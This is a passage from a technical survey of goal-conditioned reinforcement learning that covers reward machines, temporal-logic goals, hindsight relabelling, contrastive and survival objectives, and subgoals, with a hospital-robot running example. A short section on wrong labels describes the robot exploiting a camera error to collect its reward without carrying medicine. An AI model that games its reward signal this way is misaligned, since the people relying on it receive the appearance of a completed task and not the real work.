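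The machine can also supply a shaped reward that guides the agent through the stages. The method adds $\gamma\Phi(u') - \Phi(u)$ to each reward, where the potential $\Phi$ of a machine state is the negative of that state's best value when the machine is treated as a small MDP. For the robot, $\Phi$ is −0.9 for "no medicine", −1 for "carrying" and 0 for terminal states, so even letting the medicine get too warm earns an immediate extra reward of 1. In theory, the best policy stays the same because the discounted extras add up to exactly 0.9 in every attempt that ends, however it ends. In practice, shaping helped CRM and plain Q-learning in grid worlds but did not help in continuous environments.

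### Goals as formulas

Someone has to draw a reward machine for each task. With linear temporal logic (LTL), the designer writes a formula and an algorithm builds the machine. KAOS uses the same family of logic, but reinforcement learning researchers usually write $\mathsf{F}$ for "eventually" and $\mathsf{G}$ for "always" in place of the diamond and the box. They also use $\mathsf{X}\varphi$, which means that $\varphi$ holds at the next step, and $\varphi\,\mathsf{U}\,\psi$, "$\varphi$ until $\psi$". For a sequence $\sigma$ of event labels, with $\sigma[j{:}]$ as the part from step $j$ onward,

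$$\sigma \models \varphi\,\mathsf{U}\,\psi \quad\text{iff}\quad \exists j \ge 0:\ \sigma[j{:}] \models \psi \ \text{ and } \ \sigma[k{:}] \models \varphi \ \text{ for all } k < j$$

"Eventually" and "always" follow from this definition: $\mathsf{F}\varphi$ is $\mathit{true}\,\mathsf{U}\,\varphi$, and $\mathsf{G}\varphi$ is $\neg\mathsf{F}\neg\varphi$.

| Formula | Meaning for the hospital robot |
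|---|---|
| $\mathsf{F}(\mathit{medicine} \wedge \mathsf{F}\,\mathit{ward})$ | Fetch the medicine, then reach the ward |
| $\neg\mathit{ward}\;\mathsf{U}\;\mathit{medicine}$ | Fetch the medicine, and stay out of the ward until then |
| $\mathsf{G}\,\neg\mathit{warm}$ | Never let the medicine get too warm |
| $\mathsf{F}\,\mathsf{G}\,\mathit{charger}$ | Eventually go to the charger and stay there |
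| $\mathsf{G}\,\mathsf{F}\,\mathit{ward} \wedge \mathsf{G}\,\mathsf{F}\,\mathit{pharmacy}$ | Keep returning to both the ward and the pharmacy |

The first formula translates into an automaton with the same three states as the robot's reward machine. The last two are harder because the robot never finishes them. A Büchi automaton can represent such goals. Some of its states are "accepting", and a sequence of events satisfies the formula if the automaton can pass through an accepting state infinitely often. Since the automaton is finite, the agent has to reach a cycle that contains an accepting state and keep repeating it.

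### Policies that take a formula as input

To avoid retraining a hospital robot for every new instruction, Vaezipoor, Li and colleagues (2021), in *LTL2Action*, trained a single policy that receives a formula along with the state. After every step, a procedure called progression reduces the formula to what remains to be done. When the robot picks up the medicine, $\mathsf{F}(\mathit{medicine} \wedge \mathsf{F}\,\mathit{ward})$ becomes $\mathsf{F}\,\mathit{ward}$, and when it reaches the ward, the formula becomes "true". The agent gets a reward of 1 if the formula becomes true and −1 if it becomes false. The remaining formula replaces the machine state and makes the reward Markov again.

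The policy trained on random formulas about visiting letters in a grid, drawn from more than $5 \times 10^{39}$ possible tasks. Training sequences were at most five letters deep. On tasks up to 15 deep, the policy still averaged a reward of about 0.98 out of 1, while a network without progression scored 0.03.

An agent that pursued one subgoal at a time did almost as well on these tasks, scoring 0.94, but Vaezipoor and colleagues also built a small example in which it fails. Two rooms each contain a blue square, but only one also contains a green square, and each door locks behind the agent. When the task is to visit blue and then green, the agent chooses the wrong room half the time because it plans only for the blue square, a behaviour researchers call myopic.

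LTL2Action cannot learn never-ending goals, because a formula such as $\mathsf{G}\,\mathsf{F}\,\mathit{ward}$ never becomes true. *DeepLTL* (Jackermeier and Abate, 2024) therefore searches the Büchi automaton for paths to an accepting cycle and turns each path into a sequence of steps, each with events to bring about and events to avoid. It uses the learned value function to choose the most promising path, and the policy takes that path's whole sequence as input. In ZoneEnv, a simulation in which a robot drives among coloured zones, DeepLTL completed 90% to 98% of attempts on six complex tasks, compared with 14% to 93% for LTL2Action. GCRL-LTL, an earlier method that pursues one subgoal at a time, completed 85% to 89% but needed 29% to 73% more steps than DeepLTL.

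Guo, Işık and colleagues (2025), in *One Subgoal at a Time*, argued that policies should see only the current subgoal rather than the whole sequence. Long formulas give a policy trained on short sequences unfamiliar input, and showing it one subgoal at a time avoids this. Their method, GenZ-LTL, also treats events to avoid as hard constraints, as the parking rover's collision goal required. A separate value function estimates the worst violation ahead, and wherever the agent can stay safe, training maximises reward subject to its staying safe. On four long ZoneEnv tasks, GenZ-LTL succeeded in 98% of attempts and DeepLTL in 87%. On never-ending tasks with a forbidden zone, GenZ-LTL entered the zone in 3% to 7% of attempts, compared with 13% to 39% for DeepLTL.

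Jackermeier, Giuri and colleagues (2026), in *Zero-Shot Instruction Following in RL via Structured LTL Representations*, returned to whole sequences with StructLTL, which describes each step by a short logical formula instead of a list of every acceptable combination of events. They also changed ZoneEnv so that all green zones vanish when the robot first enters a purple one, and added a warehouse where the robot carries crates and vases. The table gives the range of success rates in each group of tasks:

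| Tasks | LTL2Action | DeepLTL | GenZ-LTL | StructLTL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Three zone tasks that require planning ahead | 0.28–0.35 | 0.78–0.89 | 0.49–0.65 | 0.92–0.94 |
| Five other zone tasks | 0.18–0.91 | 0.85–0.96 | 0.92–1.00 | 0.93–0.99 |
| Five warehouse tasks with complex combinations of events | 0.06–0.62 | 0.52–0.67 | 0.06–0.78 | 0.84–0.97 |

GenZ-LTL normally simplifies the robot's sensor data to "reach" and "avoid" signals. That is impossible in the warehouse, so the last row uses a version without the simplification.

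The two groups' results are compatible. When subgoals don't interfere with one another, pursuing them one at a time works about as well as considering later ones too. In the runs where it succeeded, GenZ-LTL took fewer steps than StructLTL on all eight zone tasks. When an early choice can rule out a later subgoal, the policy needs information about what comes next. Guo and colleagues acknowledge that their method can miss a solution for this reason. A hospital robot with a limited battery would often face such choices. Each group designed the tasks on which its own method won, so the exact margins matter less than the overall pattern.

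### What a learner cannot guarantee

All these success rates come from particular simulations. Yang, Littman and Carbin (2021), in *On the (In)Tractability of Reinforcement Learning for LTL Objectives*, proved that for most LTL goals, no algorithm can guarantee that enough training will produce a nearly optimal policy in every environment. To meet their standard, an algorithm must find, with probability at least $1 - \delta$, a policy whose chance of satisfying the formula is within $\epsilon$ of the best possible. The number of samples it needs may grow with the size of the environment and the precision required, but must not depend on the environment's unknown probabilities. Such an algorithm exists if and only if the formula is "finitary", meaning that some fixed number of steps always settles whether the agent has satisfied it.

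Suppose the robot faces two unmarked buttons. One opens the ward, and the other opens a storeroom that the robot can never leave. Each push works with probability $p$ and otherwise does nothing. In a second hospital, the buttons are the other way round. The goal is $\mathsf{F}\,\mathit{ward}$. Always pressing the correct button succeeds with certainty, and always pressing the wrong one never succeeds. Until a door opens during training, the robot can only guess which hospital it is in, and the chance that a door opens within $N$ pushes is $1 - (1-p)^N$. Yang and colleagues derive the lower bound

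$$N \ge \frac{\log(2\delta)}{\log(1-p)}$$

For $\delta = 0.1$, the robot needs at least 161 pushes if $p$ is 0.01 and about 16,000 if $p$ is 0.0001. Since the robot isn't given $p$, no number of pushes is certain to be enough.

A deadline removes the difficulty. If the robot must reach the ward within 100 pushes and $p$ is 0.0001, even the best policy succeeds only about 1% of the time, so a wrong guess lowers the probability of success by at most 0.01. If $p$ is large enough for the guess to matter, the robot will soon see a door open. Discounting has a similar effect. With a discount factor of 0.9 and $p = 0.0001$, the best policy's expected discounted reward is only about 0.001. The robot's reward machine produces an ordinary discounted MDP, for which learning algorithms with guarantees exist. Yang and colleagues conjectured, but did not prove, that guarantees are also possible for LTL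 objectives relaxed in a comparable way. Knowing a lower limit on $p$ in advance also removes the difficulty.

These escapes change the goal. In the discounted version of the button problem, a robot that shuts itself in the storeroom is "nearly optimal". Discounting can also favour risk. A route that takes five moves and works 80% of the time is worth $0.8 \times 0.9^4$, or 0.52, while a ten-move route that always works is worth $0.9^9$, or 0.39. Jackermeier and Abate accept this trade-off in DeepLTL because they want efficient policies. They also describe an alternative that discounts only visits to accepting states, which prioritises success but does not reward speed.

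The theorem is consistent with the high success rates above because it concerns the worst possible environment, and the test environments contain no trap that almost never reveals itself. The two literatures also use "finite-horizon" differently. Jackermeier and Abate would call fetching and delivering medicine a finite-horizon task because the robot can finish it. Yang and colleagues would call it infinite-horizon because no fixed number of steps proves that the robot will never finish. The hospital's KAOS goal, that every order eventually leads to a delivery, is infinite-horizon in both senses. Adding a 30-minute limit is not enough to make it finitary, since orders can keep arriving forever, so the hospital would also have to restrict the goal to a single order or a shift of fixed length.

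### When the labels are wrong

Every method so far assumes a labelling function that reports events correctly. In the corridor, the cell number is enough to identify each event. In a real hospital, detecting "medicine aboard" might depend on a camera, and the learner will exploit the camera's mistakes. Suppose the camera mistakes a shadow in cell 4 for medicine. The robot can then move right to cell 4, where the machine switches to "carrying", and continue to the ward. It arrives without medicine but still collects its reward on the second move, for a return of 0.9 instead of 0.59.

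This assumption is like the one about the train's speedometer, and analysts could search for obstacles to it in the same way. Vaezipoor and colleagues left open whether an agent can learn the labelling function and how it should handle the resulting uncertainty. *Learning Robust Reward Machines from Noisy Labels* (2024) addresses the related problem of learning the machine itself, which matters when nobody can specify it in advance.

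### Matching the specification to the goal

An ordinary goal vector is simplest when the current state is enough to tell whether the agent has succeeded, as with a block that must be at given coordinates. A reward machine suits a fixed procedure with a few stages, especially if the stages have different penalties. For example, the hospital could penalise jolts only while the robot is carrying medicine. An LTL formula cannot express the size of that penalty, because it is only either satisfied or not. LTL is the better choice when instructions change from day to day but refer to the same set of events, since one trained policy can then follow formulas that were not used in training.

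In *The syntax and semantics of goals*, Abel and Ho (2026) compare goal languages by what they can express and what they make easy to compute. They group temporal logic with reward machines. Both can express more than a reward that depends only on the current state, and both still allow values to be calculated backward, as they were for the corridor.

Both are also limited because a finite machine has finite memory. A reward machine can express "Bring back as many trays as you took out" if the robot takes at most three trays, since the designer can add a state for each number. Without a maximum, no reward machine is large enough. The designer then has to give the agent an external counter or write the reward as a general program, which Abel and Ho list as a separate goal language.

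## Training one policy to reach many goals

When goals are ordinary points in the goal space, the hard part is training one policy to reach them all. A robot arm might have to put a block anywhere on a table, but during training it will rarely or never reach most of those positions.

In the earlier hospital example, the loaded robot's destination changes from day to day. The robot starts in cell 3, and each of the other four cells is equally likely to be the destination. The attempt ends on arrival with a reward of 1. The discount factor is still 0.9, so the best policy earns an average of $(0.9 + 1 + 1 + 0.9)/4$, or 0.95, over the four destinations.

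### One value function for every goal

The best values for all starting cells and destinations fit into a table:

| Robot in | Goal 1 | Goal 2 | Goal 3 | Goal 4 | Goal 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cell 1 | – | 1 | 0.90 | 0.81 | 0.73 |
| Cell 2 | 1 | – | 1 | 0.90 | 0.81 |
| Cell 3 | 0.90 | 1 | – | 1 | 0.90 |
| Cell 4 | 0.81 | 0.90 | 1 | – | 1 |
| Cell 5 | 0.73 | 0.81 | 0.90 | 1 | – |

The Horde system learned each column of such a table separately, which is impossible if there are infinitely many goals and wasteful if neighbouring columns are similar. Schaul, Horgan and colleagues (2015), in *Universal Value Function Approximators*, replaced the columns with a single network $V(s, g)$, so that learning about one goal also improves the estimates for similar goals. In their "two-stream" design, one network turns the state into a short vector $u(s)$, another turns the goal into a short vector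 $w(g)$, and the value is the dot product of the two:

$$V(s, g) \approx u(s)^\top w(g)$$

To train this design, they first found vectors whose dot products reproduced the known entries of the table, then trained the networks to produce those vectors from the states and goals. In a small grid world, this was about ten times faster than training both networks directly on the values.

The network also worked for goals it had not been trained on. Schaul and colleagues trained it only on goals in three rooms of a four-room maze, and it could still guide an agent to goals in the fourth. However, its training had included the fourth room's cells as states, and the design lets the goal network reuse what the state network learns. They also supplied the correct values for training, so the experiment shows that a network can generalise across goals, but not how an agent could learn the values by itself.

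An agent that learns from its own experience usually estimates $Q(s, a, g)$, the expected return from taking action $a$ in state $s$ and then following the policy towards $g$. After a step to $s'$, Q-learning moves this estimate towards the target

$$y = r(s, a, g) + \gamma \max_{a'} Q(s', a', g)$$

or just towards $r(s, a, g)$ if the step reaches the goal. With a sparse reward, a network whose estimates start at 0 gets only zeros as targets until the agent first reaches the goal.

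*Hindsight Experience Replay* (Andrychowicz, Wolski and colleagues, 2017) illustrates the problem with a row of $n$ bits. Each action flips one bit, and the agent has to turn a random starting pattern into a random target pattern. The reward is −1 for each step where the pattern differs from the target and 0 when it matches, which is as sparse as the corridor's 0 and 1. With 40 bits there are about a trillion patterns, and an attempt of 40 flips visits at most 41 of them. Encouraging the agent to explore unfamiliar patterns would not help much, because there are far too many to try.

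### Learning from goals reached by accident

Their solution was hindsight relabelling. A hockey player whose shot misses to the right has found out how to score in a net placed further to the right. The goal influences which actions the agent chooses but not what those actions do, so the algorithm can reuse the same record with a different goal. This requires an "off-policy" learning algorithm, one that can learn from actions that a different policy chose. The method, known as HER, repeats these steps:

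1. Draw a goal $g$ and a starting state.
2. Run the current policy with goal $g$, mixing in some random actions, and record every state and action.
3. Calculate each step's reward for $g$, and store the step with $g$ in a memory called the replay buffer.
4. Choose one or more goals $g'$ that the attempt did achieve, such as $\varphi(s_T)$ for its final state $s_T$. Recalculate each step's reward as if $g'$ had been the goal, and store another copy of the step with $g'$.
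5. Draw random batches of steps from the buffer and train on them.

Suppose that the robot's destination is cell 5, but it moves from cell 3 to cell 2 and then to cell 1, where time runs out. The algorithm stores the attempt once with goal 5 and once with goal 1:

| Step | Reward, goal 5 | Target, goal 5 | Reward, goal 1 | Target, goal 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Left, cell 3 to cell 2 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.9 |
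| Left, cell 2 to cell 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |

The attempt as recorded contains no reward. With goal 1 instead, the last step earns a reward of 1. Once the network has learned that value, the target for the first step is $0 + 0.9 \times 1 = 0.9$, which is the correct value in the table above.

The robot learns nothing directly about cell 5 from the relabelled attempt. If the algorithm kept a separate entry for each goal, the entries for goal 5 would still be 0. The method helps with difficult goals because one network covers every goal. It also helps because an agent that reliably reaches nearby goals will start to end up in more distant places, which then become new goals for relabelling. Andrychowicz and colleagues call this an implicit curriculum.

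In their experiments, a standard algorithm called DQN solved the bit-flipping problem for up to 13 bits without relabelling and up to 50 with it. The 13-bit limit depends on implementation details. In *Hindsight policy gradients* (2017), DQN without relabelling learned nothing even with 8 bits, but relabelling again made the problem solvable.

The more influential results came from a simulated robot arm that had to push a box, slide a puck to a spot beyond its reach, or pick up a box and hold it in the air. DDPG, an algorithm for continuous actions, solved all three tasks almost perfectly with relabelling and none without it, although half of the training attempts at the third task began with the box already in the gripper. Relabelling worked best when the extra goals were states that the arm reached later in the same attempt, and when each step had four or eight relabelled copies. More copies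 made the results worse because too few records in the buffer still had their original goals.

Andrychowicz and colleagues also tried rewards based on the distance between the object and its target, but neither version of DDPG solved any task with them. One likely reason is that such a reward punishes the arm for knocking the box the wrong way, and in some runs the arm learned not to touch the box at all. On a real robot, the pick-and-place policy succeeded in two of five trials. After retraining with small random errors in the observed positions, it succeeded in all five. Five trials are too few to estimate a success rate, but they showed that a policy trained in simulation with a yes-or-no reward could work on a real arm.

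### When success was luck

Relabelling can mislead an agent when actions have random results. *Unbiased Methods for Multi-Goal Reinforcement Learning* (2021) proves that HER is unbiased in deterministic environments, which include many robot simulators, but that it overestimates lucky outcomes in stochastic environments.

Suppose the hospital has a faulty lift. It takes the robot to the ward 10% of the time and otherwise to the basement, where the attempt ends. The robot can also drive to the ward in six moves. Driving is worth $0.9^5$, or 0.59, and the lift is worth 0.1. During training the robot takes the lift 100 times, 20 of them with the ward as its goal. The algorithm stores each trip once with its original goal and four times with the place the robot reached as the goal.

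The buffer then contains 20 original records for the lift with the ward as the goal, including two successes, and 40 relabelled records from the ten trips that ended in the ward, all successes. The 90 trips to the basement add no relabelled failures, because relabelling turns them into successes at reaching the basement. The estimated value of the lift is therefore $42/60$, or 0.70, and the robot prefers the lift to driving.

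The error arises because the algorithm chooses the goal after seeing the outcome. *USHER* (2022) corrects it with importance sampling, which weights each record to compensate for its appearing too often or too rarely. This raised success rates in several random environments. The paper proves that the correction removes the bias in the limit of unlimited data, but leaves open how large the bias is with finite data. A crowded hospital corridor is far from deterministic, so the robot's designers would need a correction like this or a method without the problem.

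### Imitating past attempts

Goal-conditioned supervised learning (GCSL), which Ghosh and colleagues introduced in 2021, uses relabelling without any reward or value function. It treats each attempt as an expert demonstration of how to reach the states it went through. If $D$ is the set of relabelled records, the policy maximises the probability of the actions that the agent actually took:

$$\max_\pi\; \mathbb{E}_{(s_t, a_t, g') \sim D}\left[\log \pi(a_t \mid s_t, g')\right]$$

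From the attempt that visits cells 3, 2 and 1, the robot learns to move left in cell 3 when the goal is cell 1 or 2, and to move left in cell 2 when the goal is cell 1. This is ordinary supervised learning, which is usually more stable than reinforcement learning. But the method also imitates detours. From an attempt that visits cells 3, 4, 3, 2 and 1, the robot learns that moving right in cell 3 is one way to reach cell 1. In the version that Liu and colleagues describe, the policy also receives the number of steps left, so it can associate the detour with having four steps left. Lucky lift rides are a problem here too, because the policy imitates the rides that reached the ward and never learns how many did not.

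GCSL also ignores that an attempt failed. In *Autonomous Learning from Success and Failure*, Zhang, Wurzberger and colleagues (2025) showed how this can trap an agent. They started training with a policy strongly biased towards moving right. The policy never recovered, because GCSL relabelled every trip to the right as a success at reaching somewhere on the right, which strengthened the bias.

Their extension, GCSL-NF, learns from each attempt twice. The network estimates the probability that an action will lead to a goal. For relabelled goals, training pushes the estimate for the chosen action towards 1. For the original goal $g$, it pushes the estimate towards a learned similarity between $g$ and the final state $s_T$, using the loss

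$$L_o = \mathbb{E}\left[\gamma^{T-t}\, H\big(P(\text{success} \mid s_t, a_t, g),\; \mathrm{sim}(s_T, g)\big)\right]$$

where $H$ is the cross-entropy, which is smallest when the two numbers are equal. The similarity comes from the agent's own experience. A second network learns to distinguish pairs of states that were at most $n$ steps apart in the same attempt from pairs that were further apart or came from different attempts. Distances therefore take account of walls, and nobody has to define them by hand.

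With $n = 2$, the similarity is low if the robot aims for cell 5 and ends in cell 1. The robot then learns that moving left from cell 3 is a poor way to reach cell 5, which relabelling alone would not have taught it. The feedback can also penalise good moves. In the attempt with the detour, the first move to the right was correct for cell 5, but it gets the same low target as the later mistakes. The factor $\gamma^{T-t}$ gives the first move a weight of 0.66, compared with 0.9 for the last move.

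In Zhang and colleagues' experiments, GCSL-NF recovered from the habit of moving right, and it was the only method that reliably learned a simple object-pushing task. The agent got stuck without the negative feedback and learned slowly with only the negative feedback. The comparison with HER is less fair in one test, where the robot observes its surroundings only through a laser scanner. The HER agents' reward came from the distance between scanner readings, which can be small for places that are far apart. GCSL-NF's similarity network also confuses distant places that look alike, though less often.

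### Turning a classifier into a value function

Contrastive reinforcement learning also learns to tell related states from unrelated ones, but its classifier replaces the value function completely. Eysenbach, Zhang and colleagues (2022), in *Contrastive Learning as Goal-Conditioned Reinforcement Learning*, begin with a slightly different reward, $1 - \gamma$ times the probability that the next state is the goal. The attempt no longer ends on arrival, so the agent earns more by staying. The value of an action becomes

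$$Q_g^\pi(s, a) = (1 - \gamma) \sum_{t=0}^{\infty} \gamma^t\, P^\pi(s_{t+1} = g \mid s_0 = s,\, a_0 = a)$$

The weights $(1 - \gamma)\gamma^t$ add up to 1, so $Q$ is itself a probability. Imagine a clock that stops after each step with probability $1 - \gamma$. $Q$ is the chance that the agent is at the goal when the clock stops. (If states are continuous, it is a probability density.)

For a robot in cell 3 with cell 5 as its goal, the clock stops too early with probability 0.1. Otherwise the robot reaches cell 5, where it can stay by pushing against the end wall, so $Q$ is still 0.9. If the goal is cell 4, the robot cannot stay there because it can only move left or right. It has to keep leaving and coming back, so it is in cell 4 after every other step, and $Q$ is $0.1/(1 - 0.9^2)$, or about 0.53, instead of 1.

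Because $Q$ is a probability, the agent can estimate it by sampling. For each state and action in the buffer, the algorithm draws a waiting time from the clock and looks up where the agent was at that moment. This is a positive example. A negative example pairs the same state and action with a future state from a random point in the buffer. A classifier $f(s, a, g)$ then learns to tell them apart by maximising

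$$\mathbb{E}\left[\log \sigma(f(s, a, g^+)) + \log\big(1 - \sigma(f(s, a, g^-))\big)\right]$$

where $\sigma$ turns any number into a probability between 0 and 1.

To find the best classifier, fix $s$, $a$ and a possible goal $g$. Let $p^+ = p(g \mid s, a)$ be how often $g$ appears among the positive examples for this state and action, and $p^- = p(g)$ how often it appears among the negative ones. The classifier's output $x = \sigma(f)$ should maximise $p^+ \log x + p^- \log(1 - x)$. Setting the derivative to zero gives $x = p^+/(p^+ + p^-)$, and solving for $f$ gives

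$$f^*(s, a, g) = \log \frac{p(g \mid s, a)}{p(g)}$$

The numerator is the discounted chance of being at $g$ after taking action $a$, which is what $Q$ measures. The denominator does not depend on the action, so the policy can choose the action with the highest $f$.

Suppose cell 5 makes up 60% of the sampled futures after moving right from cell 3, 20% after moving left, and 30% of all futures in the buffer. The best classifier gives moving right a score of $\log(0.6/0.3) = 0.69$ and moving left a score of $\log(0.2/0.3) = -0.41$, so the robot moves right.

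The faulty lift causes less trouble for this method than for HER, because the classifier's estimate reflects that only a tenth of the futures following a lift ride are in the ward. But the buffer mixes attempts at different goals, which causes another error. The classifier estimates how often the robot reached the ward after a given move, whatever goal it was pursuing, so the first move of the drive can look worse than it is if the robot was usually going elsewhere when it made that move. Eysenbach and colleagues proved that the policy approximately improves at each round if the algorithm discards attempts that would have been much more or less likely had the robot been pursuing the goal it reached. In practice this filter could reduce performance, so they left it out of their main experiments.

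Of the methods they tested, only theirs learned to move an object from one bin to another using exact state information. With camera images as input, it succeeded less than half the time on this task and on a pushing task, but the other methods made no progress on either. *PRTS* (2026) builds on the same equivalence between values and probabilities. It favors the classifier for a practical reason, because Q-learning trains each estimate on other estimates and so passes on their errors.

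### Much deeper networks

Networks in reinforcement learning usually have two to five layers, compared with hundreds in a large language model. Wang, Bortkiewicz and colleagues (2025), in *1000 Layer Networks for Self-Supervised RL*, trained contrastive agents with far deeper ones. They stabilised training with residual connections, which add each block's input to its output, and with two other standard components. The agents started with no demonstrations, and the score is the number of steps out of 1,000 that they spent near the goal:

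| Task | Score, 4 layers | Score, 64 layers | Training hours, 4 layers | Training hours, 64 layers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Robot arm, easy push | 308 | 762 | 10.0 | 19.5 |
| Four-legged "ant", U4 maze | 11 | 286 | 2.0 | 11.4 |
| Ant, big maze | 61 | 441 | 2.1 | 11.7 |
| Humanoid, open ground | 13 | 649 | 1.5 | 11.0 |
| Humanoid, U-shaped maze | 3 | 159 | 8.7 | 46.7 |
| Humanoid, big maze | 0.06 | 59 | 12.5 | 50.3 |

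The last row shows an improvement of about a thousand times, but only because the 4-layer agent hardly ever reached the goal. Even with 64 layers, the humanoid spent only 6% of its time at the goal.

Performance often jumped at a particular depth instead of rising smoothly. With 4 layers, the humanoid fell or threw itself towards the target. With 16 it walked upright, and with 256 it learned to vault over the wall of the U-shaped maze. Performance in that maze kept improving up to 1,024 layers. Training at that depth took 134 hours, about 40 times as long as with 4 layers in the same set of runs.

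Deeper networks help partly by collecting better data. Wang and colleagues had one agent collect experience while a deep and a shallow network both learned from it. With a deep collector, the deep learner did much better than the shallow one. With a shallow collector, both did badly because the data covered too little of the environment.

Depth did not help every method. SAC and TD3, two standard algorithms based on value estimates like those in Q-learning, gained nothing from having more than four layers, even with hindsight relabelling. Contrastive agents that learned from a fixed dataset gained little. So the learning objective matters as well as network size, and other researchers have looked for objectives that benefit more from depth.

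### Reaching a goal and staying there

Nguimatsia Tiofack, Le Hellard and colleagues (2026), in *Survival Reinforcement Learning*, propose one such objective, taken from the statistics of how long patients survive. They model the hitting time $T$, the number of steps before the one that first reaches the goal. If each step that misses the goal costs 1 and the attempt ends on arrival, the value of an action is

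$$Q_g^\pi(s, a) = -\sum_{t=0}^{\infty} \gamma^t\, P(T > t)$$

A network estimates the "hazard" $h(t)$, the probability of reaching the goal at step $t$ given that the agent has not reached it before. The probability that the agent has not reached the goal after step $t$ is $(1 - h(0))(1 - h(1)) \cdots (1 - h(t))$.

Attempts that run out of time also contribute, as do patients who are still alive when a medical study ends. Suppose one attempt reaches the goal on its third step, and another stops after three steps without reaching it. Their probabilities are

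$$(1 - h(0))(1 - h(1))\,h(2) \qquad\text{and}\qquad (1 - h(0))(1 - h(1))(1 - h(2))$$

The product of the two is largest when $h(0)$ and $h(1)$ are 0 and $h(2)$ is one half. The network learns that reaching the goal takes at least three steps and that the third step reaches it half the time.

An agent that only minimises its hitting time has no reason to slow down. The simulated humanoid learned to lunge at the target at full speed and fall over on arrival, and the robot arm hit the cube so hard that it slid past its target. To measure the difference between reaching a goal and holding it, Nguimatsia Tiofack and colleagues report two figures for attempts of $H$ steps:

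$$\mathrm{SR} = P(\text{the agent is in the goal region at some step } t \le H)$$

$$\mathrm{GO} = \mathbb{E}\left[\text{number of steps, out of } H, \text{ that it spends in the goal region}\right]$$

With 32 layers, the lunging humanoid had a success rate (SR) of 100% and a goal occupancy (GO) close to zero. The success rate matches an Achieve goal in KAOS, or "eventually" in temporal logic. Occupancy is closer to "eventually go there and stay", although it also rewards arriving early. Researchers do not use "success" consistently. In the 2017 robot-arm experiments, an attempt counted as a success only if the object was near its target at the end.

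To make the agent stay, the new method changes the event it waits for. The agent must match $k$ goals in a row, and when the policy learns, all $k$ are the same goal. An agent that passes through the goal region and leaves no longer counts as having arrived. With $k = 32$, the humanoid slowed down as it approached, kept its balance and spent nearly 600 of 1,000 steps at the target. A lower bound explains why longer stays help:

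$$\mathrm{GO} \ge (1 - p_k)\big(H - \mathbb{E}[\min(T_k, H)]\big)$$

$T_k$ is the hitting time for the whole sequence of $k$ goals, and $p_k$ is the highest probability, at any later step, that the agent is outside the goal region again. If $T_k$ averages 200 in an attempt of 1,000 steps and $p_k$ is 0.1, the agent spends an average of at least $0.9 \times 800 = 720$ steps at the goal. In the tests, raising $k$ from 1 to 32 reduced $p_k$ from about 1 to almost 0 for the arm and to 0.43 for the humanoid, which has to keep balancing.

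The largest gains over contrastive learning were on long routes with robots that do not easily fall. Nguimatsia Tiofack and colleagues reported two to eight times the goal occupancy in their abstract and two to four times in their discussion of the ant mazes. In those mazes, the survival agent's ant spent about 800 of 1,000 steps at the goal, which is close to the maximum because it needed about 200 steps to get there. The survival agent had 32 layers and the contrastive agent up to 64. When the researchers made the largest maze four times its normal size and gave both agents 32 layers, the survival agent succeeded more than 80% of the time and the contrastive agent less than 30%.

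However, survival learning was only about as good as contrastive learning in the humanoid mazes, and it was worse on a difficult pushing task where random exploration rarely led the arm to touch the cube. The designer also has to choose $k$, though the values 1, 20 and 32 were enough for all 12 tasks.

### Giving the policy a direction

*Direction-Conditioned Policies for Online Goal-Conditioned Reinforcement Learning* (Swaminathan, Gondha and colleagues, 2026) keeps the contrastive objective but changes the policy's input. A policy normally gets the goal as raw coordinates. If the goal is behind a wall, the coordinates point straight through it, even though the classifier may already have learned the way around. The paper's method, DCP, encodes the robot's position and the goal with the classifier's goal network, then gives the policy the direction and distance from the position to the goal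 in that learned space. During training, the agent heads for places it has visited before, and only after training does it head for the final goal itself.

The table compares DCP with standard contrastive learning (CRL) and with a version that aims for the final goal during training too ("direct"). Time at goal is in steps out of 1,000:

| Task | Success: CRL | DCP | Direct | Time at goal: CRL | DCP | Direct |
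|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ant, U-shaped maze | 41% | 55% | 46% | 261 | 238 | 270 |
| Ant pushing a block | 46% | 43% | 20% | 143 | 182 | 65 |
| Arm, easy push | 4% | 55% | 74% | 26 | 298 | 296 |
| Arm, hard push | 29% | 48% | 69% | 126 | 281 | 247 |
| Humanoid, U-shaped maze | 0% | 8% | 0% | 0 | 4 | 0 |
| Ant playing football | 23% | 13% | 21% | 76 | 42 | 72 |

DCP beat CRL on seven of nine tasks by each measure, though not the same seven. In the first two rows, DCP is better by one measure and CRL by the other, but each result is an average of only five training runs, and these differences are well within the variation between runs. DCP's gain on the arm tasks is clearer. It comes from the new input, not the slightly larger network that input requires, because a standard policy of the same size succeeded in only 5% of attempts at the easy push.

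The hard push shows why a single measure can mislead. The direct version reached the goal in many more attempts, but after first arriving it stayed in the goal region for only 39% of the remaining steps, compared with 66% for DCP. Swaminathan and colleagues attribute this difference to DCP's training, which keeps each intermediate target for 25 steps. The agent therefore often arrives early and waits, and hindsight relabelling turns the wait into practice at holding a goal. On the football task, the intermediate targets hurt performance, and aiming for the final goal restored most of the loss. All these agents used shallow networks, so the results do not show whether a 64-layer policy would still benefit from being given a direction.

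## Reaching distant goals and choosing goals to practise

The further away a goal is, the less a single step changes the value. Suppose that reaching the goal earns a reward of 1 and the discount factor is 0.99. From $d$ steps away, one step of progress raises the value by about $0.01 \times 0.99^d$, which is about 0.008 at 25 steps but only about 0.00007 at 500 steps. If, at 500 steps, the network overrates a step backwards by 0.0001 and underrates a step forwards by the same amount, the agent moves away from its goal.

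Subgoals give an agent nearer targets. A robot that is 500 steps from the ward may be only 25 steps from the next corner, and at that distance the values are much easier to tell apart. An agent can learn its subgoals from experience, or a designer can supply them.

### Subgoals that the agent learns

Park, Ghosh and colleagues (2023), in *HIQL*, worked out how much subgoals help an agent that moves left or right along a line. Each step gives a reward of $-1$ and there is no discounting, so the value of a position is minus its distance from the goal. They assumed that the standard deviation of the network's error is $\sigma$ times the distance to the goal.

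If the goal is $T$ steps to the right, an agent without subgoals compares the positions at distances $T-1$ and $T+1$. Their true values differ by 2, and the difference between the two errors has a standard deviation of $\sigma\sqrt{(T-1)^2 + (T+1)^2}$. The probability of choosing the wrong direction is therefore

$$P_{\mathrm{wrong}}(T) = \Phi\left(-\frac{\sqrt{2}}{\sigma\sqrt{T^2+1}}\right)$$

where $\Phi(x)$ is the probability that a standard normal variable is below $x$. An agent with subgoals first chooses between the positions $k$ steps to either side, then chooses a step towards the winner. Its probability of error is at most

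$$P_{\mathrm{wrong}}(T/k) + P_{\mathrm{wrong}}(k)$$

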